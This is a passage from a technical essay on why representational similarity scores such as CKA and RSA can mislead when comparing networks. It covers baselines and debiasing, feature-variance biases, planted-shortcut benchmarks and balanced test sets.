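Cui, Kumar and colleagues used ResNet-18 to demonstrate the problem in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to every weight of a trained one. In the first layer, the CKA between the two random networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the trained network and a copy trained further on another image collection, even though those two should detect many of the same simple features.

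Their correction starts from three matrices of image-to-image similarities, one for the raw images and one for each network. They subtract from each network's matrix the multiple of the raw-image matrix that best fits it. They then remove any negative eigenvalues, because CKA requires a valid kernel matrix, and compute CKA on what is left. In the example, the random networks' score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's fell to 0.72, which is the expected order. The example used only 20 images, so some of the original 0.99 may come from the small sample, a separate problem discussed below.

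In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. They compared a ResNet trained on the large ImageNet collection with 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. They counted a pair as detected if its score was higher than nearly all the scores between random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected either none of the pairs or 28% of them, depending on how the random networks were made. Corrected CKA detected all 50. But from the fifth block on, even corrected CKA detected at most 4%.

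That is a serious limitation here, because comparisons with a component-supervised network usually use late layers. The failure may partly reflect a real difference, since the two image collections contain different classes. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that simple subtraction may not capture how the inputs affect deeper layers. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead helped in the deeper blocks, but it discarded what the earlier layers had learned.

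The correction can also remove the components. Two images with the same left digit have many pixels in common, so pixel similarity already reflects A to some extent. If the centred pixel similarities depended only on A and B, with equal weight, the correction would subtract all of an ideal component-supervised representation and leave nothing to compare. The correction is safer when raw pixel similarity only weakly reflects the components, but researchers should still report the uncorrected score next to the corrected one.

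Untrained networks sometimes set a low floor. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared trained image networks with untrained ones of the same architecture, using a version of CKA that corrects for sample size. The scores were 0.010 for ResNet-152, 0.052 for GoogLeNet and 0.058 for DenseNet-121. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.99 above, which came from two random networks and an early layer, but they show that researchers can't rely on a standard value for the floor and have to measure it for the layer, images and score they use.

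### Too few inputs

Having many units and few images raises CKA, even between unrelated networks. Random activations for different images are then almost uncorrelated, while each image is still highly similar to itself. The diagonal, which holds these self-similarities, therefore dominates both networks' similarity matrices and makes the networks look similar.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for the size of this effect in independent random data. When both layers have *P* units and there are *N* images, it simplifies to:

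expected CKA ≈ *P* / (*P* + *N* + 1)

For two layers of 512 units, this gives 0.51 with 500 images, 0.09 with 5,000 and 0.01 with 50,000. With 500 images, two layers of pure noise would score higher than the ideal network that knows only the AND label. A trained network's activations usually vary along fewer directions than the network has units, so the real inflation may be smaller.

The same paper also tested brain recordings. Shuffling the brain responses, so that they no longer matched the images given to the artificial network, barely lowered ordinary CKA. With magnetic recordings, shuffling made no visible difference.

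The debiased estimator removes the diagonal. It sets each image's similarity to itself to zero and then centres the remaining entries with divisors that allow for the missing diagonal. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between images *i* and *j*, and *n* is the number of images, the new entry for two different images is:

*ã*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ − (sum of row *i*)/(*n* − 2) − (sum of column *j*)/(*n* − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

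The rest of the calculation is the same as before, with the two adjusted matrices multiplied entry by entry. Scores can now be slightly negative, and scores for unrelated data average about zero regardless of how many units the layers have. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their paper, but later studies have often used the biased version.

Debiasing corrects for having few images, but not for recording only some of the units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives an estimator that corrects for both. Its estimates of the terms in the CKA formula are unbiased, but their ratio is still slightly biased. Missing units are mostly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network.

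Neither estimator changes the label floor. With plenty of images, the debiased score of the ideal AND network is still 0.47, because its agreement with the reference is real.

### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Debiasing formulas apply only to particular scores. A more general approach is to shuffle the order of the images in one network's matrix many times, recompute the score each time, and measure how far the true score exceeds the shuffled ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn this into a calibrated score in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In their experiments, they shuffle 200 times and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a similarity score *s* with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

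Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. This inflates the score further because more layers give more chances for a high value. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly applying the same shuffle to all layers, finding the best match each time, and using the distribution of these maxima to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't account for picking the best of many pairs.

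They applied the method to the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they grow more capable. Using 1,024 images with matching text, they compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a score based on the overlap between two networks' ten nearest neighbours for each input, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The expected value of that score for unrelated networks is the number of neighbours divided by one less than the number of inputs, so it doesn't depend on the width of the layers.

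*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that calibration may have removed part of the CKA trend. Shuffled CKA is higher in layers whose activations spread over more dimensions, so one such layer can set the threshold for the whole network. Suppose the best match scores 0.6 in a layer where shuffled pairs score 0.1, but shuffled pairs score 0.5 in another layer. The threshold is then about 0.5 and the calibrated score is 0.2, whereas calibrating the best layer alone would have given 0.56. Debiased CKA avoids this because its expected value for shuffled pairs is zero in every layer, so debiasing before calibrating the maximum makes sense.

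Other scores need care because shuffling may not bring them to zero. Of the eight measures in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, only distance correlation, debiased CKA and RSA returned to zero on shuffled pairs. Bures similarity was the furthest from zero.

The main weakness of a random shuffle for component comparisons is that it tests for any relationship at all. The ideal AND network would pass easily, since its label correlates with A and B. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) shows how much of a score can remain without correct pairs. The study compared representations across two types of data and found a linear CKA of about 0.70 for the true pairs. Replacing every partner with a wrong but similar one gave a score about 0.19 higher than random re-pairing that kept 80% of the pairs correct. Beating a random shuffle therefore shows that two networks share some broad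 structure, which the label alone can provide.

A stricter test shuffles images only within each label value, which keeps the similarity that comes from the label and removes the rest. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when the samples fall into groups, for statistical reasons unrelated to components. With many digit images and the AND label, two ideal networks that both encode A and B score 1 with the true pairs and about 0.22 after the within-label shuffle. The network that encodes only the label scores 0.47 both times, so the test correctly detects no similarity beyond the label. For XOR, the score for the two networks that encode A and B falls from 1 to 0, and the label-only network scores 0 both times.

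Two networks could pass even this test without sharing information about A or B. If both encoded stroke thickness, for example, their score would also be higher before the shuffle than after it. Passing also doesn't show that both components are present, because the score of a network that encodes only A falls from 0.71 to 0.16 under AND.

### When the untrained network seems to win

Some studies have reported that untrained networks match activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images, at least as well as trained networks do. If so, the floor set by untrained networks would be at or above the trained networks' score, which it is supposed to help interpret. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced one such result of his own to how he had normalised the brain data.

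Leutenegger compared networks with brain scans from two public datasets using RSA, with distances based on the correlation between activation patterns. In THINGS, a dataset with three participants, the untrained network had originally scored 0.030 higher than the trained one. The lead fell to 0.005 once he removed each voxel's average response within the scanning session (a voxel is a small volume of brain tissue). In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with eight participants, the untrained network was 0.012 behind under the dataset's standard normalisation. He predicted that it would lead there too if he left the raw responses unnormalised. It then led by 0.116, and the lead appeared in all eight participants.

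A pattern of activity common to all the images explains this result. If this pattern stays in the data, the correlation between the responses to two images depends largely on how strongly each image activates it. The resulting distances mostly reflect the overall strength of the response, in the brain and even more in the untrained network than in the trained one. When Leutenegger removed this structure from both sets of distances, the untrained network's lead of 0.116 became a deficit of 0.009. The untrained network was no better than the trained one at matching the strength of the response to individual images.

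He also used ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's response from a network's activations and penalises large weights. The trained network scored higher with this method in both datasets. The regression fits a separate constant for each voxel, so a pattern common to all images can't affect the result.

The evidence is limited because Leutenegger worked alone, 24 of his 88 advance predictions failed, and the untrained network's lead of 0.023 in THINGS with Euclidean distances remains unexplained. But his prediction for the second dataset succeeded on data he had not yet analysed in that form, which makes the normalisation account fairly convincing for this result. Linear CKA avoids this particular problem because it subtracts each unit's average by definition. Researchers using RSA with correlation distances can avoid it by first centring every unit of both networks over the images.

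## Does a network trained on two features look like networks trained on each?

In the digit example, A and B are equally hard to recognise, so there is no obvious reason for a network trained on both to represent one more strongly than the other. The components of a real label usually differ in difficulty, and some are much rarer than others. These differences can determine the similarity score. In experiments where researchers controlled the features, networks trained to output an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks whose task required only the easy one.

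### Training on one feature at a time

Hermann and Lampinen used three synthetic datasets. The Navon dataset contains the large letters made of small letters mentioned earlier. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Its 3,250 images cover every pair of different letters in five positions. The Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images of single objects, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, a deeper image network, to classify one feature on both datasets. The test images paired that feature with values of the other features that were missing from the training set, such as a familiar colour on an unfamiliar shape.

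They then fitted linear probes to the upper layers. In untrained networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training on a feature made it easier to decode, unless the probe was already perfect. Features the network didn't have to report became harder to decode than in an untrained network, though probes still decoded them better than chance.

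A label-only network can often use any of several features to predict its label, so Hermann and Lampinen also made versions of Trifeature in which two features always went together. For example, if every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, either feature is enough to predict the label. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. Colour is also the easiest of the three to decode from untrained networks, and texture the hardest. In some AlexNet layers, the less clearly represented feature was harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

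*Binary Features*, the third dataset, consists of strings of 32 bits. The first 16 contain an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contain a hard one, the XOR of two bits. The label matched the hard feature 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often it matched the easy feature, from 50% to 100%. They trained small fully connected networks on 256 examples. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature matched the label more often. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

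This neglect may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck so that either half gave the label. All their networks depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks and several changes to training didn't help. The 2026 paper reports that one can find networks that do respond to the photograph by treating the top-ranked directions in its spectral analysis as the most important features. But this is a special procedure, and label-only networks usually come from ordinary training.

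### Similarity between single-feature networks

Hermann and Lampinen compared networks using RSA, with five training runs per condition. For Trifeature, two networks trained on shape had an average score of 0.624. Two networks trained on texture averaged 0.408, lower than the 0.619 for two untrained networks. Networks trained on different features were even less alike. A network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature.

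In these results, the ceiling depends on the component, so a score of 0.4 would be about two-thirds of the ceiling for shape and nearly all of it for texture. The untrained network used as the floor can also score higher than a network that has learned something else, probably because training on colour suppresses shape information that an untrained network still carries. A label-only network that specialised in colour could therefore score below the floor against a shape-trained reference, even if it kept some information about shape.

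The high score between untrained networks calls for some caution because Hermann and Lampinen used distances based on correlation. Leutenegger's work on brain scans showed that such distances can favour untrained networks when all images produce a common pattern of activity. Hermann and Lampinen plot checks with other scores for the binary task, but not for these images.

### The multitask network that resembles the easy one

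Binary Features provides the most relevant result for comparisons with a component-supervised network. Hermann and Lampinen trained a multitask network to output both the easy and the hard feature. They compared it with networks trained on a single label that either always matched the easy feature or matched it only at chance, so that only the hard feature was useful.

The multitask network closely resembled the networks whose label matched the easy feature. It was much less similar to the networks that had to use the hard feature, even though it had to output that feature too. Untrained networks were also closer to the easy-feature networks. Two networks that relied on the hard feature were less alike than two that relied on the easy one. CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances gave much the same pattern.

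In this experiment, the multitask network corresponds to the component-supervised reference, and the networks trained on one label correspond to label-only networks. The label-only network that had little use for the hard feature scored high, while the one that had learned it scored low, so someone using the score to find out which network had learned the feature would have chosen the wrong one.

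In this experiment, the hard feature matched the label only 90% of the time, so the hard-feature networks learned from noisy labels and few examples. That alone could have made them differ from each other and from the multitask network. Each label also followed mainly one feature, whereas the label in a component comparison is meant to depend on several.

### More variance for the easy feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the label noise in a later study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks with a separate output for each of several independent features. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1. The networks learned to output both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

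How strongly a layer represents a feature was measured as the share of the variance in the layer's activations that a linear regression on the feature's value explained. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to the follow-up paper *Representation biases* by Lampinen and colleagues. The output layer treats the two features alike, with one linear classification for each. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

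Learning order explains part of the gap. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned earlier tend to get more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to completion on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

The remaining cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Some hidden units may respond to particular combinations of the four bits without tracking whether the total is odd, and the regression on the hard feature misses this activity. A second regression therefore included every possible combination of the relevant bits. This change alone left a large gap between the features, but combining it with training the hard feature first closed the gap and in some cases slightly reversed it. Two networks that have both learned a hard component may therefore look less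 similar because part of what each has learned consists of intermediate steps that the other does not share.

Features of equal difficulty can also explain different amounts of variance. In one experiment, some features were present in half of the training examples and others in a tenth. The rarer features explained less variance, even though the networks again learned all of them perfectly.

The number of possible answers also affects how much variance a feature accounts for. The researchers trained transformers to answer several questions about generated English sentences. Near the output, the identity of a noun, which can take many values, accounted for much more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural. They suggest this is because each possible answer has its own output unit. If a component-supervised network outputs a ten-way grade and a yes-or-no finding, the grade may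 therefore account for much more of the variance in its late layers, for reasons unrelated to the label.

The dominant feature can also differ between layers of the same network. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, maximum nesting depth accounted for most of the explained variance in the last encoder layer. Just before the output, the strongest feature was the type of the first bracket, which was the simplest feature in the set.

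### When the bias reverses

Networks don't always represent the easiest feature most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object at the same time. Networks without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, represented colour most strongly. ResNet-18, which has these connections, represented shape most strongly, although it too learned colour first and shape last. This may be because residual connections favour features that spread over a large part of the image.

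Small changes to the task shifted the ResNets' bias again. Replacing ten possible answers with two weakened the preference for shape. Adding two other objects that the networks had to ignore to the image made the biases toward colour and texture stronger than the bias toward shape.

Training methods can also affect the bias. In the small fully connected networks, a moderate amount of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly reversed the bias when combined with some common optimisers such as Adam. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature stayed ahead. The reversal appeared only at the end of training, and it did not appear in transformers trained on more complex sequences.

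Because of these exceptions, you can't tell from difficulty alone which component dominates a reference network. Similarity scores can still hide a missing component, either shape when colour dominates the reference network or colour when shape dominates it, as it can in a ResNet.

### Low variance does not mean low importance

A score that almost ignored the hard feature would matter less if that feature's 5% of the variance had no effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it had an effect by changing the activations directly. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activations predicted with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference.

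Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, except that extremely large changes also affected answers about the easy feature. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected for a feature with less variance.

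The team also kept only the directions with the most variance. With two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until at least four were kept. Each additional easy feature in the training targets moved the hard feature down about one place in the ranking of directions by variance.

Two papers suggest the same conclusion for other kinds of network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks and finds that disrupting certain directions of activity damages one computation while sparing another, even when the individual units show no such division. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, reports that two directions carry 90% of the activation variance in the language model GPT-2 but almost none of the model's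 function. CKA weights each direction by its variance, so using it to compare two layers like this would mostly measure agreement along directions that hardly affect the model's predictions.

### When different tasks look more alike than the same task

Lampinen and colleagues also measured the effect on RSA by training small networks on many pairs of features, with five runs per pair. Two networks that both computed the hard odd-or-even feature on two sets of bits scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. If the score tracked what networks compute, it would be highest for two networks trained on the same pair. Changing the distance measure or switching to a rank correlation left the pattern much the same.

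*Representation biases* shows similar results whether networks are trained on one feature or on several features of the same difficulty. Networks trained on several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other, so the easy-feature networks scored above the ceiling even though they could not do the hard tasks. In that experiment, the easy and hard features used the same input bits, so the score may partly reflect information about individual bits that both kinds of network keep.

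Lampinen and colleagues don't think a different similarity score would solve the problem. A score that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal. In their network with two yes-or-no outputs, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on the answers, and such a score would count those dimensions too. They also warn that interventions usually test features researchers have already found by other means, so a hard feature that those methods missed would go untested. This matters less for component comparisons, where researchers know which features to look for.

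### Evidence that shared tasks do raise similarity

Similarity scores can still reflect what networks have learned. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that CKA rises as two networks' tasks overlap more, even when both train on identical images.

Networks trained on related features can be only slightly more similar than networks trained on unrelated ones. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) compared 48 networks, each trained on one of 16 mathematical properties. The average CKA was 0.1375 for the eight pairs of related properties and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs. Randomly relabelling the properties would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.015). When each network learned four properties, the results were too noisy to show a clear effect. CKA was on average 0.07 ± 0.21 higher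 between networks whose training sets had four related pairs between them than between networks with none, and only seven of the twelve differences were positive.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. Park trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two line segments cross. The networks saw code names for the cities but never their coordinates, which play the role of components here. Networks trained on one type of question represented the cities in very different ways, although linear probes could decode the coordinates from most of these networks. Networks trained on two or three types had much more similar representations, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they shared no question type.

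Park's result is compatible with the earlier experiments because the tasks differ. All of Park's questions depend on the same two coordinates, so each additional task gives the network another reason to represent them. The easy and hard features in the work of Lampinen and colleagues are independent, and learning one doesn't require learning the other. A label-only network has just one task, so it is closer to Park's single-task networks, where CKA could be low even though the coordinates were decodable.

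*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why networks with similar representations sometimes compute similar functions. It shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. But a network that must keep working when noise disturbs its weights has to use a representation specific to the task. If ordinary training favours such robust solutions, similarity is more informative about function than the worst cases suggest. However, the exact analysis covers linear networks, which can't compute a hard feature such as XOR.

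### Scoring a label-only network against a multitask reference

Suppose a label depends on an easy component and a hard one, and the multitask reference gives the easy one ten times as much variance, as in the example with 50% and 5%. If the layers contained no other variance, a label-only network's CKA with the reference would be 0.995 if it encoded only the easy component, 0.77 if it encoded both equally, and 0.10 if it encoded only the hard one. Real layers contain other variance, so actual scores would be less extreme, but a network that encodes both components can still score lower than one that encodes only the easy one.

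Researchers can check for this before computing any similarity score. They already have the component values used to train the reference, so they can measure how much of the reference's variance each component explains on the test images. If one component explains most of the variance, a high score is mainly evidence about that component.

Another control is to train a network on the easy component alone and score it against the same multitask reference. This is a much stricter baseline than an untrained network. If the label-only network doesn't score higher than the easy-component network, its score provides no evidence that it learned the hard component. It may still have learned it, though, because a label-only network that represents both components equally might also fail to score higher.

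Using a separate reference network for each component keeps the easy component from hiding the hard one in the reference. But the results for texture and the odd-or-even feature show that two networks trained on the same hard component may not resemble each other much. Each reference therefore needs its own ceiling, the similarity between separate training runs, and its own floor, the similarity to networks trained on the other components. If the floor reaches the ceiling, as it did for the odd-or-even networks, the similarity score can't show whether the label-only network learned the hard component, and a probe for that component is more informative.

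## Can similarity scores tell apart networks that rely on different features?

Lampinen and colleagues found that similarity scores can fail on hard features, but the scores should at least separate networks that rely on an obvious shortcut from networks that don't. *RESI* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on this task and five others. The benchmark, revised in 2025, covers 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

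### A test with planted shortcuts

In the image version of the test, Klabunde and colleagues added a small coloured dot at a random position in every image. Each class had its own colour, so a network could predict the class from the dot without recognising the object. They trained three groups of five networks, with different random seeds within each group: one group on images with randomly coloured dots, one on images where 75% of the dots indicated the class, and one on images where all of them did. For text, the shortcut was an extra token or word in the input, and for graphs it was a label code included in each item's features.

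All 15 networks then processed the same test images, this time with randomly coloured dots. Networks that had learned to rely on the dot lost accuracy, which confirmed that the groups behaved differently. Klabunde and colleagues also trained groups at 25% and 50%, but left them out because their accuracies were not clearly separate from those of the other groups. They computed each similarity measure on the last hidden layer for every pair of networks. If a measure responds to the features networks rely on, pairs from the same group should score higher than pairs from different groups.

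Fifteen networks make 105 pairs, of which 30 come from the same group. To summarise how well a measure identifies these 30, one sorts all the pairs from most to least similar and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of pairs so far that come from the same group, and recall is the share of the 30 same-group pairs already found. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 if all 30 come first, and about 30/105, or 0.29, if the order is random. Mistakes at the top of the list lower the area most. One different-group pair in first place lowers it to about 0.90, while one same-group pair in last place lowers it only to about 0.98.

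The table gives this area for five measures. GraphSAGE and GCN are graph networks, and Flickr is a graph of photographs linked by shared properties. SmolLM2, like BERT, is a language model. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and ImageNet100 contains photographs from 100 classes. Jaccard similarity finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one.

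| Measure | GraphSAGE, Flickr | GCN, Flickr | BERT, SST2 | SmolLM2, SST2 | ResNet18, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

On the image dataset ImageNet100, CKA separated the groups perfectly for six of the seven architectures and scored 0.87 for the seventh, a large vision transformer. So CKA can detect a large difference in the features networks rely on, despite the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

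For BERT on SST2, CKA scored 0.38, not far above chance. In 70% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, it still gave a network a higher similarity to a member of its own group than to a member of another group. The best score among the 24 measures was only 0.64, reached by three measures that all compare nearest neighbours. These BERT networks differed clearly in accuracy, so the low scores don't mean that the shortcut had no effect on them.

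Differences in pretraining may partly explain these results. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from several pretrained versions with different seeds, so two BERTs in the same group may look different because of their pretraining. The SmolLM2 networks all started from one pretrained model, and CKA separated them much better. But ALBERT, a variant of BERT, also started from a single pretrained model, and CKA scored only 0.58 for it on SST2.

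CKA's results also varied between architectures. On Flickr, it was perfect for GraphSAGE but at chance for GCN. Across all six tests in the benchmark, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs, and no measure did well everywhere. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) makes a related objection to comparisons between networks and the brain. It argues that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as corresponding, and that nothing settles which correspondence matters for recognising objects. Planted shortcuts help to settle this for artificial networks, because researchers know in advance which networks should match.

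Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what their networks learn, and that two networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside. A low result in the benchmark could therefore mean that a measure failed to detect a similarity, or that the networks in a group had less in common than expected from their training.

This design is best used to test a similarity measure before comparing a label-only network with a component-supervised one. Researchers can use their own architecture and data to train several networks that rely on only one component and several that rely on both. If the measure can't separate these groups, its score for the label-only network won't be informative. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a label-only network may differ from the component-supervised one in subtler ways than a network that reads coloured dots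 does.

### Different features with the same distances

The random dots in the test images are essential to this experiment. Suppose one network classifies by the object, another by the dot, and the last layer of each encodes only the predicted class. If the dots in the test images always matched the class, the two networks would make the same predictions, and their CKA could be 1. With random dots, their CKA would fall to about 0.

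Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that this kind of problem affects comparisons between networks and the brain. Two systems can use different features and still get a high RSA score if those features are correlated across the test images, because RSA only compares how far apart each system places the images. The related paper *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* points out that researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of biological vision, yet these networks fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology. These failures are compatible with high RSA scores if such scores are easy to obtain without shared features.

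Suppose that, on the digit images, one network encodes only A, the left digit, and another encodes only whether the image has a grey margin. Each feature is present in half of the test images. If the correlation between the features across the test set is *r*, the CKA between the two networks is *r*². RSA gives the same value when the test set is large. If the margin matches the digit in 95% of the images, *r* is 0.9, so the two networks score 0.81 although they have no feature in common.

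The same thing can happen with two real components. If A and B have correlation *r* and the reference encodes both equally, a network that encodes only A scores √((1 + *r*²)/2) against the reference. The next table gives both scores for different test sets.

| How often the two features match | Correlation | A-only network against margin-only network | A-only network against reference (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
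| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matching features are A and the margin in the middle column, and A and B in the last column. In the bottom row, the images contain no information that separates the two possibilities, so no similarity score can tell them apart. More images of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not lower the scores.

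Repeating a comparison in other settings may not help either. Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, criticises treating agreement across experiments, measurement techniques and species as principled evidence. Several studies could agree only because the same features occur together in all their images.

### Choosing the test inputs

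Researchers can lower these scores by choosing test inputs in which the features vary independently. Two components and one suspected shortcut, each present or absent, give eight combinations. Including the same number of images of each combination makes every pair of features uncorrelated. An A-only network and a margin-only network then score 0 against each other, and the A-only network's score against the reference falls to 0.71. The networks don't need retraining, because only the comparison images change.

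Making the components independent of each other also makes each one independent of the label for XOR, but it can't for AND. The left digit must be 1 whenever the AND label is 1, so A and the label correlate in any test set where both vary.

The alternative for AND is to hold the label fixed by using only images labeled 0. A network that encodes only the label then gives the same activations for every image, so it can no longer score well by separating the two classes. CKA is undefined when the activations don't vary at all, and in a trained network it would depend on whatever small variation remains. But removing the images with two 1s creates a correlation between the components. If the three remaining combinations are equally common, A and B have a correlation of −0.5, because a 1 on one side now guarantees a 0 on the other. The score of a network that encodes only A rises from 0.71 to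 0.79.

Making 1s rare reduces this side effect. If 90% of the images show two 0s and 5% show each of the other two combinations, the correlation shrinks to about −0.05 and the A-only score returns to 0.71. Few images then contain a 1, so researchers need a larger test set to measure how the networks represent 1s. They could also report two scores, one for a balanced set of all four combinations and one for images with a fixed label, because each set removes a different source of similarity.

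Another limit of balanced inputs is that researchers can balance only the features they have thought of and can measure. If thicker strokes are more common in images of 1s, a network that encodes thickness could resemble one that encodes A even after researchers balance A, B and the margin.

Some combinations may also be rare or missing in real data. Researchers can create them by editing images, as Klabunde and colleagues did with the dots, but a network may respond unusually to images unlike those in its training data. A low score on such images could mean that the networks rely on different features, or that they respond similarly to ordinary images but differently to unusual ones. Comparing scores on the original and balanced images helps to show how much the choice of images affects the scores, though it doesn't explain the difference.

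Balancing also does not stop an easy component from dominating the reference, or remove similarity that comes from irrelevant information that both networks encode, such as the position of the digits.

### Networks pretrained on the component tasks

Another experiment is closer to the comparison between label-only and component-supervised networks, although its components are tasks rather than image features. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on simple decision tasks. In one task, the network receives two streams of signals, waits through a delay and then chooses the stronger one. In a second task, it has to choose the weaker one. A compound task combines the two, so the network has to wait and then choose the weaker signal.

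Guilhot and colleagues compared reference networks, which trained only on a compound task, with networks that had first trained on all, some or none of its subtasks. While learning the compound task, some pretrained networks could adjust all their weights, and others only their input weights. Each condition had 72 networks with different settings, such as the activation function, and each comparison paired networks with the same settings.

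Earlier work had found that recurrent networks solve a compound task by combining the patterns of activity they use for its subtasks. Guilhot and colleagues therefore expected the fully pretrained networks to be most similar to the reference, the partly pretrained ones less similar, and the untrained ones least similar. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) produced this order, but CKA and Procrustes distance did not.

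CKA and Procrustes compare the shape of the path that activations trace over time, while DSA compares the rule for how activations change from one moment to the next. DSA combines the activations at each moment with those from earlier moments, fits a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one, and compares the two networks' matrices using a modified form of Procrustes analysis. It is sensitive to differences in the speed or order in which two networks pass through similar states.

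Guilhot and colleagues also tested whether larger differences between representations went with larger differences in accuracy on the compound task. Only DSA showed the expected relationship across 3,456 comparisons, but it explained just 12% of the variation. DSA could distinguish full, partial and no overlap between two networks' training tasks, but not finer degrees of partial overlap.

The result is encouraging for DSA, but the expected order was predicted from earlier findings rather than measured directly in these networks. CKA and Procrustes may have missed a real difference, or the networks may have differed less than Guilhot and colleagues expected in what those scores measure. Guilhot and colleagues don't establish why the two scores failed. In simpler simulations with known dynamics, DSA was only slightly better at ignoring noise.

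The order also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with Mamba, a newer architecture for processing sequences. As measured by DSA, even untrained Mamba networks were about as similar to the reference as most of the trained ones, and partly pretrained networks were closer to it than fully pretrained ones. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's internal dynamics are already rich enough for such simple tasks, so most of the learning happens in the layers that read them out. If so, DSA applied to the internal state would miss that learning. DSA also needs activity that unfolds over time, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't produce when it processes a still image in a single pass.

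## Must two networks that learned the same components have similar representations?

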